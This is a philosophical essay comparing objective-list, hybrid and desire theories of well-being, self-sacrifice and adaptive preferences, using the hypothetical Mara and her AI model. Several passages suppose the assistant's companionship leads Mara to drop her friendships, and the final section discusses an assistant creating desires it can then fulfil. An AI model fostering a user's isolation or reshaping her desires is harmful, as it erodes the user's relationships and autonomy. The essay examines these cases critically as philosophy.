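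Shemmer's requirement that an advisor be able to justify her advice would be a sensible rule for an assistant. If an assistant advised Mara to stay at home, it should be able to give reasons that she, or someone she has good reason to trust, could assess. It should not just tell her that an informed Mara would agree, because she has no way to check that.

In the contented withdrawal case, an honest assistant could tell Mara at the start that she would object to this future if she could see all of it now, but that in a few years she would no longer object. She could then decide which of these two reactions to go by, as Carlsmith thinks she must in any case.

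## Objective-list and hybrid theories: goods that do not depend on being wanted

If what is good for Mara depends on what she would want with full information, we have to decide whether to use her informed preferences from before or after she loses interest in her friends. Objective-list theories avoid this choice because they count some things as good for people whether or not they want them. If friendship is one of these things, losing her friends is bad for Mara in at least one way, however she feels about it.

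### Losses that nobody minds

Some losses seem bad for people who never find out about them. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker imagines an amateur detective who spends the last five years of her life trying to explain a child's disappearance. She dies believing she has solved the case, but she is wrong. She had all the pleasure success would have brought her, yet her life still seems to have gone worse than if she had been right.

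Desire theorists can agree about the detective, because she wanted to solve the case and didn't. They have more trouble with a loss that a person wouldn't mind even if she knew about it. The philosopher David Brink, quoted in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, thinks a simple life without challenge or growth is very bad for anyone with normal abilities. If a person would still choose such a life after informed reflection, Brink counts that against her life.

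Aristotle held that we want things because we think them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this point against desire theories, and it also supports objective-list theories. If friends were good because we wanted them, a friendless person could remove the harm by losing interest in friendship. But someone who notices that she has stopped caring about her friends may well think something is wrong with her, and even see a doctor.

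Hooker has a procedure for deciding whether something belongs on the list:

1. Imagine two lives that a person might lead, as alike as possible except that one contains more of the thing in question.
2. Ask whether the life with more of it is better for her. If not, the thing does not belong on the list.
3. If it is better, look for another explanation. Extra knowledge, for example, might have brought her extra pleasure.
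4. If no other explanation works, add the thing to the list.

Hooker thinks knowledge passes because a person can know more without enjoying life more or having more friends. A hedonist will disagree at step 2, because hedonists consider two lives with equal pleasure equally good. According to the encyclopedia entry, a list can rest only on judgements like these, but the same is true of hedonism and the desire theories.

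### Three lists

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends a list of six goods. Fletcher also has six, and Hooker has five.

| | Fletcher | Hooker | Reichlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | yes | yes | yes, with other close relationships |
| Achievement | yes | yes, if significant | yes |
| Knowledge | – | yes, if important | yes |
| Autonomy | – | yes | yes |
| Pleasure | yes | yes | – |
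| Happiness | yes | – | – |
| Self-respect | yes | – | – |
| Virtue | yes | – | – |
| Aesthetic experience | – | – | yes |
| Health | – | – | yes |

The lists overlap more than the table suggests. Fletcher leaves out knowledge to avoid counting it twice, since gaining it can already be an achievement. Hooker would count the appreciation of beauty as a kind of knowledge if beauty is objective. Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) gives almost the same list as Hooker's.

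Pleasure and virtue are more controversial. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, because it seldom brings lasting satisfaction. Hooker excludes living a morally good life because we feel sorry for people who have no friends or know nothing important, but not for people who behave badly. He argues that blame alone doesn't explain this difference, since people can blame someone they love and still feel sorry for them. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally* replies that beauty and morality both belong on the list.

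### What the goods have in common

Critics of these theories often ask what makes the items on a list good, and why other things are missing. Perfectionists answer that the items develop human nature. Thomas Hurka defended a theory of this kind, influenced by Aristotle, in 1993. On this view, knowledge is good for people if acquiring it is part of human nature. The theory could explain why friendship is still good for Mara after she loses interest in it, since she is still a social animal.

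The main difficulty for perfectionists is to describe human nature in a way that produces a plausible list. Cruelty and self-deception come naturally to people too. A perfectionist who leaves them out because they are not worth developing is relying on some standard other than human nature, which was supposed to provide the standard. Reichlin also objects that perfectionists tend to rely on disputed metaphysics, to hold up one ideal life for everyone, and to value only what is unique to humans. This last restriction would exclude health, which is plainly good for people but is also good for other animals.

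Reichlin's own explanation is that the goods on the list are desirable, which means that:

- most people want them most of the time
- most people who get them are glad of them, even if they did not want them before
- the satisfaction they bring lasts
- people who have them without noticing can come to see how much they benefit
- people miss them badly when they lose them

Revenge fails the third condition because the satisfaction it brings soon fades. Health meets the last condition particularly well, since few people think about it until they fall ill.

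Reichlin's conditions are about most people, so the fact that Mara doesn't miss her friends doesn't refute them. But her case does raise the question of why most people's reactions should settle what is good for someone who doesn't share them. Reichlin answers that the reactions only reveal what is good, and that basic features of human nature explain why it is good. This brings the theory closer to perfectionism than Reichlin intends. Fletcher thinks a list may not need a deeper explanation, because "all explanation stops somewhere", and a hedonist can't say much about why pleasure is good either.

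### What Mara gains and loses

On an objective-list theory, a fulfilled wish can harm a person in more ways than on any theory discussed so far. She is worse off if she loses more of the goods on the list than she gains, even if her wish was fully informed and lasted a lifetime, and she enjoys what she gets and never regrets it.

The contented withdrawal seems to be a wish of this kind. Mara loses her friendships and stops learning, and her lack of regret does not reduce either loss. She isn't lonely, so nothing in her new life is painful, but a list theorist can still say she is worse off. According to *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* (2019), bad things can block the goods in a person's life but have no negative weight of their own, so harm always consists in missing goods.

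Mara may not have lost friendship if the assistant is now her friend. Reichlin describes friendship as sharing feelings and experiences, so Mara's fondness for the assistant would not make it her friend if it has no feelings to share. If it did have feelings, her loss would be smaller, though she would still have stopped learning.

On Fletcher's and Hooker's lists, the withdrawal also benefits her in one way, since her pleasure is 26 instead of 20. If we could measure her lost friendships (F) and lost learning (L) on the same scale as pleasure, she would be worse off only if F + L were greater than 6. Heathwood points out that a complete theory with several goods needs principles for comparing them. A list without weights can rank two lives when one has at least as much of every good and more of some, but not when one has more pleasure and the other more friendship.

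Hooker, drawing on earlier work by Hurka, gives part of an answer by arguing that the more of a good a person already has, the less she benefits from a little more of it. Someone with many achievements and no friends would gain far more from a first friend than from another achievement. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, describes a similar "balancing" view, on which the relative value of two goods depends on how much of each a person already has. Mara would have had plenty of pleasure anyway, so the extra 6 adds fairly little, while the withdrawal takes away even her last friend. This is good reason to think she is worse off, although Hurka admits that an immense amount of pleasure might still make up for the lack of everything else.

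In the mistaken move, Mara has 15 less pleasure than she would have had at home. Her frustrated later desires matter only if they were for things on the list. If she wanted to see her old friends, she has lost something more, but if she wanted a bigger kitchen, she probably hasn't. Winning the post was an achievement, and Hooker agrees with Hurka that difficult achievements are worth more than easy ones, so her assistant's coaching may have made hers a little less valuable. She is probably worse off on Fletcher's and Hooker's lists, but Reichlin would need to know what she lost besides pleasure.

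The lists differ most on the knowing gift. Mara loses 8 in pleasure by giving it, but on Fletcher's list her generosity may be good for her as a virtue. Hooker would count her generosity only as an achievement or for what it leads to. Reichlin leaves virtue off the list because virtuous people too often end up unhappy, so the gift could easily be a sacrifice.

### Goods that leave people cold

If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, it might be good even for someone who feels nothing for it. Railton objected to this kind of alienation.

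Fletcher replies that nobody can have the goods on his list without caring about something. A friend has to feel affection, and a person who achieves something must have aimed at it. Therefore, a person whose life is full of these goods can't be completely indifferent to it.

Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, points out that this reply doesn't work for every list, because a person can know something without having any positive attitude towards it, and might be happy without valuing her happiness. Reichlin adds that wanting a friend to be happy is different from wanting to have friends. Fletcher's reply is also of little use to someone like Mara, who no longer has the friendships. It implies that she would feel affection for her friends if she had any, but she could answer that she doesn't want to become someone who feels that way.

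Hooker accepts that a good can benefit someone who doesn't want it. In one example, a woman resents a relationship for years, although it is one of the most important things in her life. Eventually she concludes that it was good for her all along. Hooker thinks she is right, and that it would have been good for her even if she had died without realising this. Her resentment was still bad for her, and might have outweighed the benefit.

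The example is convincing partly because the woman changes her mind. If she had kept resenting the relationship while fully understanding what it gave her, fewer people would agree with Hooker. Reichlin relies on such changes of mind, predicting that most people who don't want friendship will come to value it once they try it, as many shy people do. Reichlin admits that a few may never value it.

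Mara is easier to persuade than someone who has never cared for company. She had friends and enjoyed them, so a list theorist's claim that friendship is good for her fits at least part of her experience.

### Is a list elitist?

Critics also call objective-list theories elitist, because a philosopher who lists what is good for people seems to be telling them how to live. The encyclopedia entry replies that a theory could be both elitist and true. The lists also include more ordinary goods than the charge suggests. Reichlin regards collecting stamps as an achievement, though not counting blades of grass, and Hooker thinks that knowing one's own failings is better for a person than knowing the general truths of physics.

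Another reply is that autonomy is on many lists. On Hooker's account, a person is autonomous to the extent that she has important options, her choices reflect her values, and she has thought about those values at least once. Forcing friendship on Mara would therefore reduce her autonomy for the sake of another good. But autonomy isn't clearly a reason to leave her alone. Hooker says that a person lacks autonomy if someone else controls her choices by controlling her values, so a list theorist would want to know what led her to stop wanting friends.

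Autonomy is only one good among several, so others could outweigh it. A better reply is that a theory of wellbeing doesn't determine what people may do to each other. As Fletcher points out, something can be good for a person without anyone else having the right to impose it on her.

### Hybrid theories

Parfit suggested that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have seen "only half of the truth". Knowledge or love may do little or nothing for a person who takes no pleasure in it, and pleasure in many other things may be worthless too. What benefits people may be to have these goods and strongly want them. Heathwood (2020) notes that Parfit did not commit himself to this view, but other philosophers have developed it:

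- Joseph Raz holds that wellbeing consists mainly in the successful pursuit of worthwhile goals.
- Robert Adams holds that it consists in the enjoyment of what is excellent.
- Susan Wolf gives a similar account of meaning, which she thinks is one part of a good life. It arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness".

The enjoyment need not come at the same time as the good. Adams imagines someone who swims the English Channel, cold and anxious for most of the way, and savours it afterwards. But the person must enjoy the good itself. Hurka points out that enjoying chocolate while reading poetry is not the same as enjoying the poetry. If an assistant taught Mara some chemistry and she enjoyed only the assistant's jokes, she would not be enjoying chemistry.

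Woodard explains that many hybrid theorists treat a thing's objective value and the person's attitude to it as two conditions, both of which it must meet to benefit her at all. One simple way to express this is to multiply the two. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we could give scores to an evening's worth and to Mara's enjoyment of it:

| | Worth | Enjoyment | Plain list: add them | Both required: multiply them | Holistic: add the sum and the product |
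|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A course she enjoys | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| A chat with the assistant | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A course that bores her | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

It is hard to accept that enjoyment adds nothing to wellbeing when its object has no value. Hooker imagines giving a man called Ajay a drink to savour every night before bed. The drink serves no worthwhile goal, but it surely makes his life slightly better. Adams could reply that physical pleasure is usually enjoyment of being alive and healthy, which is excellent in itself. This reply may work for the drink, but not for someone who enjoys counting grains of sand.

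Hurka makes the opposite objection, that a good can be worth a lot even if the person doesn't enjoy it. If Picasso had painted only for the money, his life would still have been considerably better than if he had earned the same money by counting blades of grass.

Woodard suggests an alternative, holistic theory in which worth and enjoyment each count for something alone, but each counts for more when the other is present. The last column of the table shows one example.

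The choice between these versions can affect what we should do for people. Heathwood imagines rewarding a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis. Suppose Madonna's music is worth 1 and the friend's enjoyment would be 9, while the figures for Davis are 5 and 2. Multiplying worth by enjoyment gives 9 for Madonna and 10 for Davis, which implies that we should buy the Davis ticket, and that seems wrong. The holistic formula gives 19 and 17, which implies that we should buy the Madonna ticket. Steven Wall and Sobel argue that many well-known hybrid theories give a person's own attitudes too small a role.

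### When Mara no longer wants friends

Suppose an old friend suggests meeting several years into Mara's contented withdrawal, and she has no wish to. If a good benefits her only when she wants or enjoys it, reviving the friendship would not benefit her unless she came to want or enjoy it again. A hybrid theorist therefore seems to agree with the later Mara that she is missing nothing.

But Mara would otherwise have kept her friends and gone on wanting them. If we judge each life by the desires she would have in it, as Parfit did with *King Lear* and the party, her years with friends would have contained a good that she wanted and enjoyed, which her actual years lack. A hybrid theorist can consistently say that nothing Mara now rejects would benefit her, and that she is worse off for having come to reject friendship.

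Some hybrid theorists can reach this verdict more easily than list theorists can. If chatting with the assistant has no objective worth, and pleasure in worthless things adds nothing to wellbeing, her gain in pleasure does not offset her losses. If those evenings have some worth, or if pleasure adds to wellbeing on its own, the theorist again has to weigh her gains against her losses.

*The Missing Desires Objection* would question the case itself, because it argues that nearly everyone has a lasting desire for friendship, even people who never seem to act on it. An extreme introvert may want friends but avoid them because others have hurt her, or because she hates changing her routine. If Mara is like this, she still wants friendship, and seeing her old friend could benefit her after all.

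This may be true of many people who withdraw, but the case stipulates that it isn't true of Mara. The paper allows for rare exceptions, arguing that friendship is not part of wellbeing for people with neither the desire nor the capacity for it. Mara has the capacity and lacks only the desire. If people like her exist, hybrid theorists have to say that friendship would not benefit them as they are, while Hooker can say that it would.

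### What an assistant would protect without being asked

An assistant guided by an objective list would pay attention to things Mara never mentions. If she began turning down invitations to keep her evenings free, or dropped a course, it would count this as a loss even if she were cheerful. It would be most concerned about her last few friendships. It could not wait for her to complain, because she never does in the contented withdrawal case.

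It could suggest that she invite someone over on Thursdays, or spend part of the evening teaching her something she wanted to learn, and it might not have to refuse her anything. It would need to do this early, while she still wanted friends, if a hybrid theory is true. Reminding her of an old friend several years later would benefit her only if the reminder also revived her interest.

The assistant could not know how much each good is worth, since philosophers have not agreed on any weights. It would also know little about the friendships. A weekly dinner with someone who belittles Mara looks the same in her calendar as dinner with a good friend. A list is a guide to what is good for people in general, and Reichlin allows that some people flourish with almost none of a good on the list. A woman who thrives on solitude and a woman who is slowly losing her friends might send an assistant very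 similar messages.

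## Whether a person can knowingly want what is worse for them

Mara moved abroad because she was wrong about what life there would be like, and she began her evenings with the assistant without seeing where they would lead. But she wants to pay for the stranger's treatment even though she knows what it will cost her and has thought it over. If the gift leaves her worse off, more information would not have prevented it.

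People often make smaller choices like this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Crisp remarks that giving blood feels to him like a minor sacrifice. The donor gives something up and gets nothing in return. Going to the dentist doesn't feel like a sacrifice to him, because he is accepting pain now to avoid pain later.

### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that some desire theories imply that a person cannot knowingly choose what is worse for her. He was criticizing the view, which Brandt once held, that a person's interest lies in whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, when she has full information.

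His example is a father of modest means who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. After careful thought he takes his own life so that his life insurance will pay for it. The sons finish their education and live happily. Nearly everyone would call this self-sacrifice, but the theory implies that it was not:

1. An act is self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, the person knows what it will cost her, and it is worse for her than something else she could have done.
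2. If an act is voluntary, it is what she most wants to do.
3. If she is also fully informed, it is what she most wants to do with full information.
4. According to the theory, what she most wants to do with full information is best for her.
5. So an act that is voluntary and fully informed cannot be worse for her than the alternatives.
6. Therefore, if the theory is true, fully informed self-sacrifice is impossible.

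Many philosophers accepted the argument, including Brandt himself. The economist Amartya Sen had already accused such theories of "definitional egoism".

Overvold uses "want" for anything that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty. This protects step 2 from the objection that people sometimes do their duty without wanting to, but it makes the theory in step 4 much less attractive. It is plausible that people benefit from getting what they long for, but not that they benefit from getting whatever they are moved to pursue.

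### Leaving out some desires

Overvold kept a desire theory but proposed counting only informed desires for things that could not happen at a given time unless the person existed at that time. The father's sons can go to college after his death, so his desire that they go does not count toward his own interest. His desires for the rest of his own life do count, and he gives up fulfilling them.

The stranger can recover whether or not Mara exists, so Mara's desire for that recovery, which has strength 10, does not count either. Her total is then −14 if she gives the money away and +14 if she keeps it. Overvold allows that the stranger's recovery might also make Mara happy. In that case her desire to be happy would count, because she has to exist to be happy.

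This restriction excludes too much, as Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life did. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, points out that under this restriction too, a devoted sports fan gains nothing when her team wins, since the team could win without her. Parents would likewise gain nothing from their children's success, except through its effects on the parents themselves.

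The restriction also counts desires that it should arguably exclude. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, gives the example of wanting to help someone learn to ride a bike. A person has to exist to help, so this desire counts in full, even if helping means buying the bike at considerable cost. Mara's result therefore depends on exactly what she wants. Her total is −14 if she wants the stranger to get the treatment, but if she wants to be the one who pays for it, her 10 counts again and her total is −4.

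*A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) proposes that only what a person wants for her own sake is good for her. This rule handles the fan better, since she may well want the victory for her own sake. Barrett denies that the rule is circular, though it might seem so if wanting something for one's own sake just means wanting it because it is good for oneself.

### Adding up the whole life

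Heathwood thinks desire theorists can count all of a person's desires. In his view, the trouble comes from ranking lives by which one she prefers. A summative theory instead ranks lives by how well each would fulfil the desires she would have in it, and she may prefer a life that ranks lower.

Heathwood says that if the father had chosen the longer life, he would have felt guilty about his sons from time to time, got over it, and gone on to many satisfying years. That life could easily contain more fulfilment than the shorter one, even counting his great wish for his sons. The father can know this and still choose the shorter life.

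For Mara the sums are:

| | She gives the money | She keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for the stranger's treatment (strength 10) | +10 | −10 |
| Later desires of her own (total strength 14) | −14 | +14 |
| Total, counting every desire | −4 | +4 |
| Total, leaving out the desire to help | −14 | +14 |

She is worse off by 8 if every desire counts, and by 28 if her desire to help is excluded. On the global version with full information, however, the gift is best for her, and it would still be best if her later frustrations came to 1,400, as long as she continued to prefer that life.

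Heathwood also objects to the global version because people change their minds about their lives. If Mara came to regret the gift at sixty, the same life would be the best one for her by her preferences at forty but not by her preferences at sixty. He thinks it makes no more sense to say how good a life was relative to a particular time than to say how long it was relative to a particular time.

A defender of Overvold might doubt that anyone who vividly understood both lives would choose the one with less fulfilment. Heathwood answers by imagining an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she enjoys a life of luxury while everyone else is miserable, and she no longer minds their misery. In the second, she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and she no longer cares that they do. She sees that the first life would fulfil far more of her desires, but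 she can't bring herself to choose it. Her choice seems perfectly intelligible, which is enough to answer the doubt.

The summative theory has the odd result that the more Mara cares about the stranger, the less she sacrifices by giving. If her desire to help had a strength of 15, giving would come to +1 and keeping the money to −1, so the gift would be good for her. Heathwood would presumably accept this. He says that giving to charity is no real sacrifice for a man who would be wracked with guilt if he gave nothing, although the man still deserves praise for it. That seems right about the man who would feel guilty, but it is less convincing about a woman who feels no guilt, gives away her savings and may never hear how the treatment went.

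### Sacrifices in the present

The father and Mara are both worse off later because of their choices. Heathwood also considers Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but helps at a soup kitchen instead because she thinks it is right. Nothing after Friday depends on her choice. Since she stays at the soup kitchen all evening, she apparently wants to be there more than she wants to dance. If so, she seems to get what she most wants and sacrifice nothing.

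Heathwood replies that we have to judge the evening of dancing by the desires she would have had while dancing. Suppose that at the soup kitchen her desire to be there has a strength of 6 and her desire to dance a strength of 4, so her evening scores 6 − 4 = 2. At the disco, her desire to dance might have risen to 9 and her desire to help might have fallen to 2, for a score of 7. Choosing the soup kitchen then leaves her 5 worse off, although she never wanted to leave. Heathwood doubts that she has made a sacrifice if she would have spent the night at the disco wishing she were helping.

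Mariqueo-Russell finds this incomplete because it doesn't match how some sacrifices feel. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out dull leaflets about air pollution may feel at the time that she is acting against her stronger desire. Mariqueo-Russell explains this by arguing that desires don't always move people in proportion to their strength. For example, a severely depressed man longed to attend his son's wedding and had electroshock therapy to prepare for it, but on the day he could not get out of bed. It is hard to believe that he didn't really want to go. If a strong desire can fail to move someone, people can act on a weaker one instead, and the leafleter can knowingly do what fulfils her desires less well.

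Heathwood has also suggested that only desires for appealing things count. On this view, someone who follows an ideal benefits if they embrace it but not if they obey it grudgingly. Mara's total would be −14 if she gave out of a grim sense of duty and −4 if the idea of helping delighted her. Mariqueo-Russell objects that a parent may be eager to save her children despite terrible harm to herself, and that this is still self-sacrifice. But the view can account for this by adding up her wellbeing over her whole life, provided that she loses enough later on.

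### Ideals and care

Robert Adams observes that a love of truthfulness or human dignity may lead someone to tell the truth, or refuse to abase herself, even when doing so harms her greatly and benefits no one else. He calls the desires behind such choices "idealistic".

Overvold's restriction doesn't help here, since a person has to exist to tell the truth. A theorist could exclude idealistic desires, much as Sidgwick set aside what people want benevolently for others. Heathwood thinks this goes too far as well. Some people care so much about justice that a just verdict is what they want most, and it seems wrong to say they can't benefit from getting it. On a summative theory, the verdict can benefit them even if what they gave up for it leaves them worse off overall.

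The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that what is good for someone is what one ought to want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares for her. Mara's sister might admire the gift, and might even have made the same gift herself, but still wish for Mara's sake that she had given up less. Darwall can therefore distinguish what matters from Mara's point of view, which includes the stranger's recovery, from what is good for Mara.

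Shemmer objects to appealing to a benevolent advisor because benevolence already means aiming at someone's wellbeing, and this objection seems to apply to care as well. Darwall can answer that care is an attitude towards the person herself, and that wanting things for her follows from it. His account still leaves open what Mara's sister should want for her. If the sister were a hedonist, she would want Mara to have a pleasant life. If she accepted an objective list theory, she might think Mara's generosity was good for her. Darwall's account therefore explains how the gift could be a sacrifice but doesn't settle whether it is one.

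### Wanting to be badly off

Mara wants the stranger to recover. She doesn't want to be worse off, and would gladly keep her savings if someone else paid. But a person who loathes himself might want to be badly off for its own sake, and this leads to a paradox.

Suppose a person's only desire is to be badly off. If he is badly off, his desire is fulfilled, so a simple desire theory implies that he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his desire is frustrated, so the theory implies that he is. The theory therefore leads to a contradiction in either case.

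The case does not depend on Epimenides having only one desire. *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2007) gives him a desire of strength 5 for an apple, which he doesn't get, and a desire of strength 10 for his life to go badly.

- If his life goes badly, this second desire is fulfilled, and his total is −5 + 10 = +5. His life then goes well.
- If his life does not go badly, the desire is frustrated, and his total is −5 − 10 = −15. His life then goes badly.

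The contradiction arises only when a life is near the line between good and bad. If Epimenides had frustrations totalling 20 besides the missing apple, fulfilling his wish would raise him only from −25 to −15, so he would be badly off without contradiction.

Simple hedonism avoids the paradox because the value of a pleasure doesn't depend on whether anything is true. Feldman's version, on which pleasure in something true is worth more, still faces it. So does a theory that lists true belief as a good. A person may believe that his life is going badly, and if that belief is true, its value could be enough to make his life go well, which would make the belief false.

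Heathwood responds with a similar puzzle that doesn't involve wellbeing. Someone might want most of his desires to be frustrated, and in some circumstances that desire is fulfilled if and only if it isn't. Everyone has to deal with this puzzle, perhaps by denying that anyone can have such a desire, and desire theorists can then give the same answer about wanting to be badly off. Bradley replies that wanting one's life to go badly seems possible, and is paradoxical only if one already accepts a desire theory.

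*Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) shows that the denial has strange consequences too. Suppose a man wants to be badly off with a strength of 10, but can't resist some peanuts that he wants with a strength of 20. There is no contradiction at first, because he is well off and his desire to be badly off is unsatisfied. As he eats, his craving fades. The denial implies that once it drops below 10, he must stop wanting to be badly off, although he would insist that only his appetite had changed.

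Bradley considers two ways of excluding the troublesome desire:

- A theorist could count only desires for things worth wanting. But a man who has done terrible things may want his life to go badly out of a sense of justice, and we might think better of him for it.
- A theorist could ignore desires about one's own desires. But a smoker who wants to lose her desire to smoke seems better off when she loses it.

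Skow's own solution is that desires can be fulfilled to a degree, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete fulfilment. Suppose wellbeing can range from −40 to 40, and the wish to be badly off is fulfilled in proportion to how far below zero a person is. Epimenides then has a wellbeing of −4, because his wish is fulfilled to a degree of 4/40 = 0.1 at that level, which adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the −5 for the missing apple. The man who wants only to be badly off has a wellbeing of exactly zero.

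This is the most promising of these solutions, because it lets people want what they seem to want. Its drawback is that it rules out a desire to be badly off that is completely fulfilled when a person's wellbeing is just below zero and not at all fulfilled when it is just above. Skow also has no general account of degrees of fulfilment. He suspects that someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer has partly got what she wanted, but he can't say in general which desires can be partly fulfilled.

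Some theorists, including Dorsey, base wellbeing on what a person judges to be good for them. Their theories avoid the original paradox, because it is incoherent to judge that being badly off is good for oneself. But Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, constructs another paradox for these theories. In the example, Pythagoras distrusts the number ten and judges it good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good come true. Nine already have. If this judgement also comes true, the total is ten, so it has not come true.

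These paradoxes are a problem for theories that tie wellbeing to a person's attitudes, but they don't cast doubt on the case of Mara, who knowingly makes a gift that leaves her worse off. This is because her wish is about the stranger, and her own loss is only something she accepts in order to fulfil it.

### Helping with a sacrifice

One could object that the assistant did not really serve Mara by helping with the mistaken move, because with full information she would have wanted to stay. That objection does not apply to the gift, because her words, her intention, her desire and what she would want with full information all agree. An assistant that sends the money does what she wants in every one of these senses, but according to hedonism and the summative desire theory, it leaves her with less wellbeing than if it had not sent it.

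Mara's assistant doesn't fail her by helping her give money to a hospital, even if the gift leaves her worse off. In the same way, a nurse who takes blood from a willing donor hasn't failed him, though he goes home a little worse off. The assistant would fail Mara if it hid the cost from her or sent the money to the wrong hospital.

On the summative theory, moving abroad lowers Mara's wellbeing by 14 and making the gift lowers it by 8, so someone who judged the assistant only by her wellbeing would count both against it. To tell the two cases apart, they would have to find out what Mara knew when she asked.

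## Desires shaped by circumstance or by the assistant

In the knowing gift, Mara wanted to help the stranger before the assistant did anything. In the contented withdrawal, she stopped wanting friends because the assistant kept her company. A theory that simply adds up desires treats these cases alike, since it weighs desires by their strength, regardless of where they came from. But some people want little because they have never been able to get more, and others want something because somebody made them want it. Fulfilling such desires may not do them much good.

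### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Jon Elster gave the name "adaptive preferences" to those people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He used them to question utilitarianism. If someone fenced off the grapes, a utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would see no loss to the fox, because he thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

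LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's notion concerns only a mental process that relieves the discomfort of wanting the impossible, and assumes no particular view of what is good for people. The economist Amartya Sen focused more on the results. People who have been poor for a long time often come to terms with it and want very little, so a measure of fulfilled desires makes them look better off than they are.

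In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum gives examples from India. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She didn't complain, because she thought things would always be this way. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to expect more.

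To see the argument against desire theories, suppose one of these women wants clean water with a strength of 10.

1. While she wants it and lacks it, the summative theory counts −10 against her life.
2. If she gives up wanting it, the −10 disappears.
3. The theory therefore implies that giving up has made her better off by 10, though her water is as dirty as before.
4. But lacking clean water is no less bad for her once she is used to it.
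5. Therefore, the theory is false.

A summative theorist can accept step 3 and still explain why someone should bring her water. If it arrived, she would probably come to value it, and her life would then score +10 rather than 0. The women in Andhra Pradesh fit this prediction, since they were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. More awkwardly for the theory, making them discontented was bad for them unless it led to improvements. A programme that taught them to want clean water and then failed to get them any would have lowered their score from 0 to −10.

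Nussbaum concludes that existing preferences are a poor basis for a country's fundamental principles. She rejects both "subjective welfarism", which treats all existing preferences alike, and "platonism", which gives no weight to what people want. In her capabilities approach, which develops an idea of Sen's, she asks what people are actually able to do and be. The political goal is to give people these abilities, not to require that they use them. For example, a government should make sure that a woman can eat well, but she may still decide to fast.

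### Settling for less

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that Nussbaum confuses preferring something with yearning for it. In Baber's sense, people prefer one thing to another if they are disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with the relevant information. When the grapes later come within reach, the fox jumps for them, so he preferred them all along. Jayamma would likewise take a better job if she could get one. Since she has good reason to think she can't, she sensibly avoids the frustration of longing for it. She is badly off because she is not getting what she prefers, as a preference theory implies.

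This explains why improving a person's life is usually better than changing her to fit it. Baber, who was dieting, no longer craved cheese but would have been better off with a convincing low-calorie Stilton. It also explains how someone can get what she prefers and still have a miserable life. A woman may stay with an abusive husband because the alternative is sleeping on the street. Staying is better for her than the street, but she would prefer a third option that nobody has offered her.

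Baber criticizes Nussbaum for speculating about what Jayamma thinks. Baber's own claim that Jayamma would take a better job is also a guess, though a very plausible one. A larger difficulty is that these preferences are partly hypothetical, so Baber's argument defends a form of informed-desire theory, not the theory that counts only people's actual desires. The argument also doesn't work for someone who could have more and turns it down. Baber accepts that such people exist but thinks they are less common than the critics suppose.

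Bruckner (2009) offers these people a different defence in *In defense of adaptive preferences*. He argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is how the person appraises them. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to love it. If she would endorse her new preference on reflection, there seems to be nothing wrong with it, even though she would never have swum if she could still run. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour might not endorse his preference, because he might be embarrassed to realise why he holds it.

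Bruckner's test works well for the swimmer. It is less reliable for a woman who has learned since childhood that she deserves little, because she may also endorse her low expectations. Khader warns in the chapter *Adaptive preferences* that treating such cases as a lack of autonomy makes it especially easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Khader thinks adaptive preferences can instead be defined by their effect on wellbeing, using an idea of wellbeing that leaves room for different cultures.

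### Giving someone a new desire

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit the preference or by changing the preference to fit the facts. An assistant could do either. It could also create a desire it can fulfil, as the addictive drug in Parfit's example does every morning.

Whether changing a person's desires benefits her depends on how they are added up. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) compares four rules for doing this. Suppose a woman has fulfilled desires with a total strength of 8 and one frustrated desire of strength 2. An assistant then either gives her a new desire of strength 5 or removes the frustrated one.

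| Rule | At first | New desire, fulfilled | New desire, frustrated | Old frustrated desire removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism: fulfilled desires only | 8 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Summative formula: fulfilled minus frustrated | 6 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Proportionalism: fulfilled as a share of all | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Antifrustrationism: frustrated desires only, as a minus | −2 | −2 | −7 | 0 |

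On the first three rules, creating a desire and fulfilling it makes her better off. On the last, which the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended in 1998, it leaves her neither better nor worse off. Fehige thinks it matters whether people's desires are frustrated, but that nothing is gained by creating extra desires in order to satisfy them. Peter Singer once tentatively proposed a similar view, on which a new desire is like a debt in a ledger and fulfilling it only pays off the debt. This is an attractive account of Parfit's drug, since each injection only satisfies a craving that the drug caused.

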